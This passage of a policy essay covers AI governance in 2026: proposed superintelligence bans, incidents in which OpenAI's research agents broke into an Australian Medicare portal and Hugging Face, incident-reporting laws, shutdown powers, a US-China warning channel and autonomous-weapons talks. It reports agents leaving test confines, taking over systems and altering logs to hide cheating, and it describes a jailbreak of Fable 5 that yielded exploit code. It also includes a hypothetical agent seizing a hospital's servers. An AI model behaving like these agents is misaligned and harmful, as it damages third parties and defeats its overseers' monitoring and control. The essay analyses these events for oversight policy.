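The two approaches overlap more than the ratings suggest, since MIRI's agreement also provides for sabotage if everything else fails. The agreement adds a limit that everyone knows beforehand. With threats alone, one government may regard a new data centre as ordinary business while another sees it as a bid for domination. A published ceiling and a register of chips would make such a misunderstanding less likely. However, threatened sabotage could begin to work immediately, whereas a treaty would take years to negotiate.

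### From national bills to a treaty

Legislators have started with national bans, such as the one Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar have proposed in the United States. On 8 September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls it the first such bill in the world. His campaign group, ControlAI, has also given a draft bill to Democratic and Republican congressional offices.

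National laws alone would not do much, because developers in other countries could carry on. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of the British House of Lords, argues that rival powers still have a reason to agree, because a race could make them lose control of their own military systems. He wants the UK to lead the effort. The UK could propose a text, but the ceiling in either draft would have little effect until the United States and China accepted it.

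MIRI acknowledged that the political will for its agreement did not exist and sketched a slower route. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips, then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would test inspection methods while negotiating the ceiling. A government could start locating its own chips without waiting for anyone else.

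## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents as a test of emergency response

The draft treaties assume that officials could find a dangerous training run and stop it within hours. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 give some idea of how fast companies and governments respond. In June, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The damage was far from catastrophic, but both cases tested the six steps of an emergency protocol.

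### Hugging Face

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last column shows which step each event belongs to.

| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Detect |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Detect, decide |
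| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and takes it offline | Verify, contain |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | Decide |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having contained the intrusion and told law enforcement, announces it | Contain, notify |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
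| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI; about five and a half hours later, staff start stopping the tests | Detect, contain |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | Verify, notify |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Notify |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models involved | Contain, decide |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion before OpenAI, which had developed the agents. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its agents were responsible. By then, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and the FBI knew about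 it.

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not who was running the agent. To reconstruct the attack, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A ban on open-weight models with strong hacking skills might also deprive defenders of a tool they need in an emergency, unless companies give verified responders another way to get help.

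Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not switch them off because nobody had identified their source. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

OpenAI had three earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff who investigated the June alert found that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network, but they let the test continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what colleagues had seen in May, or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating.

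A simple red line would probably have worked better than case-by-case judgement. OpenAI could have required staff to stop any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, and to get a named executive's approval before restarting it. The tests would then have stopped in May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The executive might still have approved a restart, but would have had to consider the evidence first.

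OpenAI is now writing a protocol along these lines. It will list which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert. It estimates that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made this estimate after using hindsight to improve the monitoring, and the next incident may look different.

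OpenAI led the investigation, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June, when it would have been easiest to prevent. An investigator with legal powers could have set a wider scope.

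### The Medicare portal

The Australian case became public in September, and documents presented to parliament in November added details. Times in the table are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, and the main source is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent obtains non-public files from the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity | Detect |
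| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Notify |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | Notify |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber-intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | Verify, notify, contain |
| 17 September | Services Australia briefs the responsible minister's advisers | Notify |
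| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | Notify |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | Notify |

OpenAI sent its warning 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after recording it. Services Australia then took about five and a half days to confirm the flaw and close the portal. The agency's executives decided to close the portal before any minister was involved.

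The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. But the Australian government had not noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have stayed hidden without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the incident only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search old records. By October, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

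ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Verifying an incident can conflict with notifying people quickly, and OpenAI handled that conflict badly. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within four days of reading the email, so an incomplete warning in August would have been enough for it to act. Kwon accepted this and apologised at the hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he also promised immediate notice in future.

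The Signals Directorate helped with Australia's forensic investigation. A separate "rapid review" looked at how the government should handle such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia and the Signals Directorate among the bodies that ran the review, so agencies that had handled the incident also helped draw lessons from it. The government published 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders cannot judge how well the review explained why government systems had missed the intrusion. Albanese had said investigators would examine that question.

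There was apparently no criminal investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told parliament nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face, by contrast, had gone to law enforcement within days, before it knew who was responsible.

### What the reporting laws would have required

The reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act generally start when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe it happened. The last column applies each deadline to the Medicare case, assuming that the incident is reportable and that OpenAI learned of it on 12 August.

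| Rules | What counts as an incident | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Latest date for Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 14 August |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | 17 August |
| | Death | 10 days | Same | 22 August |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | 27 August |
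| California's Senate Bill 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | 27 August, or 13 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 15 August |

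Any of these dates would have been at least two weeks before 10 September. But OpenAI probably did not have to file a report under any of the three. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest fit, but the agent took little of value from a portal outside Europe, and the EU's rules may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use. California's law probably did not require a report because nobody had died or been injured and the harm was far from catastrophic. New York's law was not yet in force.

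California's deception clause might apply to the Hugging Face case. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter logs and outputs to hide their cheating, in a test designed to measure hacking. It is debatable whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge.

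Under all three sets of rules, the report would also go to the wrong place for an Australian victim. An official in Sacramento or Brussels could pass on the warning, but Services Australia needed to hear directly from OpenAI. A reporting deadline also wouldn't speed up detection. Even a one-hour limit would have started only when OpenAI found the incident, up to 54 days after the agent entered the portal. Legislators would need to add a duty to monitor agents and review their records within a fixed time.

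Australia may write a broader rule. Its review recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behaviour (when a system does things its users did not intend) and for cyber incidents involving AI agents. This wording would cover the Medicare intrusion without requiring a death or a billion-dollar loss. The government accepted the recommendation on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no duty and set no start date. The rule will also need to distinguish levels of severity, because if a developer had to report every minor misstep by millions of agents, the serious cases could be lost among the minor ones.

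### The pauses that companies chose

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. Work with these models can restart one task at a time, under tighter network controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company locked away the model's weights and delayed training runs for its frontier models.

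In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, it announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this decision to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

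Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses slowed the companies down in a race, so they are evidence of restraint. But the companies chose what to stop and for how long, and OpenAI's condition for restarting was its own confidence. Three halts in about two months suggest that the first safeguards were not enough.

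Senate Bill 53 would not have allowed California to order any of the pauses. It lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework. If OpenAI's framework required a pause and the company carried on, the state could seek a penalty, but a company spending billions on a new model could afford to pay it. New York's law will work in much the same way.

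### Who could order a model switched off

The US government did force a model offline in 2026, though for a different reason. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using either one, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

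Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the restrictions to a finding by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models and found that they could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also causes harmless requests to be refused more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

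Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government cut off a widely used product for more than two weeks over an ability that other products already offered. Acting on incomplete evidence can still be right in an emergency, but the government was wrong to have no published standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify action, and no quick way to compare Fable 5 with models already on sale.

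An export control is also badly suited to stopping a dangerous model. The law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* notes that the order restricted access by nationality, yet Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. A company that could separate its users by nationality could have kept serving Americans. It could also have kept running an internal research model, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, as long as only American staff used it.

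Other governments have more direct powers, but these mostly cover products. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let the authorities suspend a service in serious cases, but they do not apply to systems that a developer does not offer to the public. Australia plans a new regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but has not yet passed the law to create it.

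California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered training as well as release. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, including modified versions. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

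Under the clause, the developer, not the state, would have decided when to use the switch, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The clause did not cover copies of open-weight models on other people's computers.

Even so, OpenAI's experience shows why the clause was useful. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved. On 29 July, they shut down another version they had missed. A company cannot promptly switch off a model if it does not know where every copy is running, and a legal duty to prepare for a shutdown would have given OpenAI a reason to find out beforehand.

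### What earlier studies had recommended

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, considered three emergencies: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The Hugging Face attack was a limited version of the first. The dispute over Fable 5 resembled the third, but involved hacking rather than biological weapons. The paper urged the US government to improve its ability to detect such threats and to prepare a response to each.

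Some of the arrangements needed to detect incidents now exist. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks or misuse. METR researchers also work inside the company. But these arrangements are voluntary and involve only one developer, and METR has no power to issue orders.

In a 2025 RAND study of loss of control, Somani and colleagues called for clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. Companies are beginning to write them. OpenAI is defining levels of severity for misbehaving agents, and Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. For the most severe class, Anthropic would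 start countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. A scale like this could have helped the Commerce Department in June, but governments have not agreed to use it.

*AI incident reporting* (2024), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked the UK government to record failures in its own use of AI, look for gaps in the incident data regulators collect, and build a central team that could investigate and respond.

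Australia's experience suggests that creating such a team is not enough. The country had launched an AI Safety Institute early in 2026, but Services Australia treated OpenAI's email as an ordinary security problem and did not contact the institute. On 19 September, an adviser in the minister's office texted the agency's head of cybersecurity to ask whether the institute was involved. He said it was not, and the adviser suggested contacting it on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

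## Warning channels between states

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat in a public mailbox for a day and a half before anyone in Australia read it. The United States and Australia are allies and the harm was small, so the delay was mainly embarrassing. A similar intrusion between the United States and China would be more dangerous, because the victim's government might mistake it for a deliberate attack. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

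### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024), about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, reached no concrete agreement and scheduled no further meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations mismatched because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans gave a long presentation on evaluating and monitoring AI, while the Chinese complained about export controls.

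At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. They added the incident channel when they met in Washington in September.

The United States and China each published a short text. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House version, which creates a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI) and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue is due "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout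 and sets the next exchange "in November". It also mentions a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Trump uses "super intelligence" (SI) as a new name for AI in general, but the fact sheet, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), applies it only to "the applicable emerging technologies". In a dispute, an official who wanted to avoid an awkward call could use this difference to argue that an accident with an ordinary chatbot was not an SI incident. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording".

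Neither text contains any working rules. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. But he warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. His remarks settled little about how the channel would work, as the table shows.

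| Question | September texts | Bessent's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | An "incident", with no definition | A "serious" incident |
| Who sends it? | No answer | The country whose model is involved |
| Who answers it? | No answer | No answer |
| How fast? | No answer | Promptly, with no time limit |
| How do companies report to the channel? | No answer | No answer |

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu also asked who would sit at each end, and whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

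### The November meeting

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the promised exchange took place at the level of leaders. Published accounts do not describe a separate session for specialists or give operating rules for the channel. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

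The most specific result came from Bessent's television interview with CNBC. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported him saying that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This resembles a red line, but it is one side's summary of a conversation. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control and did not mention military action in that remark.

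Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

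### If an agent disabled a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes from the test, looks for more computing power and takes over the servers of a hospital in Chengdu. Doctors lose access to patient records and laboratory results, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

The hospital detects the failure within minutes, but the developer may not know for days. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese investigators then try to verify what has happened. They can see an automated attacker working through rented servers in several countries, including the United States, but cannot tell whether it is an accident, a crime or a US intelligence operation.

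The present arrangement would stall at the third step, notification. As Bessent describes it, the country whose model is involved should give the warning. But US officials have nothing to report, because the developer has not noticed the escape or is still checking. The state reporting laws would not help, because their deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident.

China could call first, but its officials might hesitate because a call would reveal that the hospital was vulnerable and how much their investigators could see. If they did call, no published rule requires a particular American office to answer or sets a time limit for doing so. Whoever answered would have to find out which company was responsible, perhaps by calling each large developer in turn. Each developer would have to search its records and might miss the intrusion, as OpenAI missed the Medicare intrusion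 in its own records for weeks.

Once the developer knows about the attack, it can probably contain the agent quickly by shutting down the test. Beijing still has to decide how to respond. Washington's assurance that the attack was an accident would be weak evidence, since a government that had ordered it would say the same. Shutting the agent down would not prove it was an accident either, because it would show only that somebody in America controlled the agent.

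An early warning would be much more convincing. If Washington sent the addresses of the affected servers before China had traced the attack, the hospital could lock the agent out, and a government attacking on purpose would not want to help it do that. The developer should therefore have to report a suspicion before confirming it, and send the details later. Some of these reports would be wrong, but a false alarm about an accident does much less harm than staying silent and having Beijing conclude that the attack was deliberate.

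Christopher LaRoche similarly wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. He thought a hotline could help.

The case is harder if the model is Chinese and open-weight, and a criminal in a third country uses it against a hospital in Ohio. China's government would be no more aware than anyone else that the attack was under way, and the developer could not switch off a copy on the criminal's computer. It is also unclear whether the attack would count as an incident involving a Chinese model. Brookings lists the treatment of open-source models among the issues the two countries still have to address.

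### Three older mechanisms

States have built warning systems for other dangers that cross borders. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Soviet officials had acknowledged the accident only after a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. The World Health Organization can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under rules that took effect in 2007.

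| | Hotline | Nuclear convention | WHO emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "emergency", with no definition | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | A report is due if an event meets two of four criteria; the WHO's head then decides whether to declare an emergency |
| Who warns | Either leader | The country responsible for the facility | The country where the event occurs, though the WHO can also follow up other reports |
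| Deadline | None for sending a message; each side must deliver messages promptly to its leader | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to report it |
| Record | Both leaders used it in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war | No country reported the release behind a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 | Eight declarations from 2009 to 2024, some of them late |

The hotline between Washington and Moscow has the vaguest rules and arguably the best record. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States sent aircraft towards the USS *Liberty*, a navy ship that Israeli forces had attacked. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. The hotline carried written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than speech, and operators tested it every hour.

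States could easily copy the hotline's permanent staffing, written messages and regular tests in an AI channel. But Johnson also had the advantage of knowing where his own aircraft were when he used the hotline. A president today may not know what a private company's AI agents are doing, so states could not rely on that advantage in an AI channel.

The nuclear convention is more useful here. It makes a country responsible for reporting accidents at facilities run by companies under its jurisdiction, so a government cannot stay silent on the grounds that the plant is private. It also calls for a short first notice with the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by further information as it becomes available. Each country must name a contact point available at all hours.

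The convention's weakness is that it depends on states to report honestly. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia might have argued that the duty to report did not apply. Other countries could still measure the cloud and estimate its origin. An AI agent that hides its actions may leave no comparable evidence, which is another reason to require developers to monitor their agents.

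The WHO's rules offer the best model for a trigger. A country must report an event if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes: whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. An AI version might ask these four:

- Has the incident interrupted an essential service?
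- Is it still spreading?
- Has the system escaped its operator's control?
- Could the victim mistake it for a hostile act?

The hospital attack would meet all four criteria. The Hugging Face attack would have met the last three while it was under way, if the victim had been Chinese. The Medicare intrusion would arguably have met only the last two. Requiring only two criteria would set a low threshold for a call between governments, given how many organisations OpenAI has had to warn about its agents. Requiring three would keep the line free for serious cases, and companies could warn the other victims directly.

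The WHO's timetable would be too slow for AI, because its rules allow a country three days to report an event. Declaring an emergency can take months. In 2014 the WHO did not declare one over Ebola in West Africa until August, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak, and by then nearly 1,000 people had died. But the WHO can ask a country about an outbreak it has not reported, and can declare an emergency over that country's objections. The American–Chinese arrangement has no equivalent third party, so the two governments can keep an incident secret if both prefer to.

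### Why rivals accept a channel and refuse a ban

A warning channel requires very little of its members. Neither the United States nor China would have to slow its research, admit inspectors or give up chips. If China promised to call and then didn't, the United States would be no worse off than before, whereas it could lose its lead if it obeyed a ban that China secretly broke.

The United States and China both benefit from preventing mistakes, even while they compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected, but the leaders still discussed AI safety. Their delegations had also discussed it in Geneva in 2024, on the day the United States announced new tariffs on Chinese goods.

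The American and Chinese governments disagree about what the channel between them should lead to. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead makes him more comfortable with talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". China wants the United Nations to have the central role in global rules and calls the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

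AI would also be harder to negotiate over than nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that arms control talks mainly concerned states threatening each other, while AI also brings threats from non-state groups and misaligned systems. In the United States, many competing companies develop AI, so the talks have to include more people.

Sceptics can fairly reply that states can easily ignore such a promise, and that a channel without rules is only symbolic. American and Chinese defence officials already had a telephone link in February 2023, when a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, and the Chinese side declined. CISS sees a risk that strategic competition will overshadow the AI dialogue too, and notes that Beijing has not publicly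 set out a clear agenda for it. CISS also treats the Hugging Face attack as a reason to continue the dialogue.

The hotline's history is a partial answer to the sceptics, because its rules came after it opened. The line had been open for eight years when, in 1971, the two superpowers promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. An AI channel could develop in the same way, though probably faster, because the technology is changing so quickly.

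The sceptics are mostly right for now, because a warning channel would not have helped the hospital if no company had to supply a warning and no named office had to answer it. Most of the changes needed are domestic. The United States could require developers to call a federal duty office within hours of suspecting that an agent has entered a foreign network, and China could require the same of its own companies. Neither step needs a treaty. The two governments would then have to exchange contact details, agree on what triggers a warning and rehearse a scenario like the one in Chengdu.

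Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These talks would be harder because each side would have to reveal something about what its models can do.

### Countries that buy their AI

Most countries build no frontier models and have no part in the American–Chinese channel. An escaped agent could disable a hospital in Nairobi or Bridgetown as easily as one in the United States or China, but neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to warn countries outside the channel.

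A call would also achieve little if nobody could act on it. Rich countries reportedly have about 500 incident-response teams, which trace and contain computer attacks and failures, while poor countries have six. With only six teams, most of the world's poorest states would have none. Even Australia, which has a national cyber-intelligence agency, took days to close the Medicare portal after OpenAI's warning.

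On the same day that governments adopted the nuclear notification convention, they also adopted one on assistance, which lets a country hit by a nuclear accident ask others for experts and equipment. A similar agreement for AI could let a government without its own team of experts borrow one, ideally from a list that states had drawn up beforehand. The visiting experts would need access to sensitive systems, so the government would have to decide in advance whom it trusted.

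Barbados has demanded a more direct power for countries to cut off a model they have bought. The protection this would give depends on where the model runs. If it runs on computers in Barbados, officials can disconnect them. If it runs in an American data centre, officials can stop local hospitals and ministries from using it, but they need the seller's help to shut down an agent that is already using stolen passwords elsewhere. A contract would therefore have to require the seller to stop the buyer's agents within a stated time of a request, and to hand over records of what the agents had done.

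The power to switch off a model would also be of little use to a government that could not manage without it. If a health service relied on the model for scheduling and prescriptions, switching it off might do as much harm as the malfunction, so staff would need a manual alternative that they had practised.

At present, foreign governments have more to fear from someone else shutting off the AI they use. In June, for example, a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from customers everywhere. A small country is unlikely to change American export law, but it could buy AI jointly with its neighbours and insist that every contract include a cut-off clause and require notice of any planned withdrawal, except in an emergency.

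## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

While Trump and Xi were discussing human control of military AI in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were trying to make such control a legal requirement. Governments have been debating since 2013 what to do about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. This is the longest-running multilateral attempt at an AI prohibition. At the latest conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, the countries agreed to spend two more years working on rules that may not be binding.

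### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. States adopted it in 1980, and 128 have joined, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Each country chooses which protocols to accept.

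The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. Governments influence one another, so the true odds differ, but drafters still have a strong reason to remove anything that even one country dislikes.

The consensus rule also has the benefit of keeping military powers in the talks, since nobody can outvote them. A protocol they accepted would have a good chance of binding the countries that make the weapons. A country that disliked a new protocol could let it pass and refuse to join, but opponents block it anyway, probably because other governments would start to treat it as the standard and judge everyone by it.

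Experts first met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them. Support for a treaty has grown since, but the main opponents have barely changed their positions. Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018) reported that 26 of the 88 countries at that year's talks wanted a complete ban, while Russia, the United States, Japan and Israel did not. France and Germany proposed a political declaration on the key role of people in using such weapons. Russia was willing to accept this weaker text, but the meeting adopted neither the declaration nor a ban.

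By 2021 a majority of the parties wanted some kind of curbs, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*, and the United States and Russia again led the opposition. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* counted 76 countries ready to negotiate binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention.

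The weapons developed faster than the talks. In 2019, Swissinfo's *Killer robots* reported that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, was calling them "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

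### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

The ICRC wants a treaty in two parts. The first would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long an army may use them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has a similar plan, but would ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control rather than unpredictable ones.

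Four weapons illustrate where the lines would fall:

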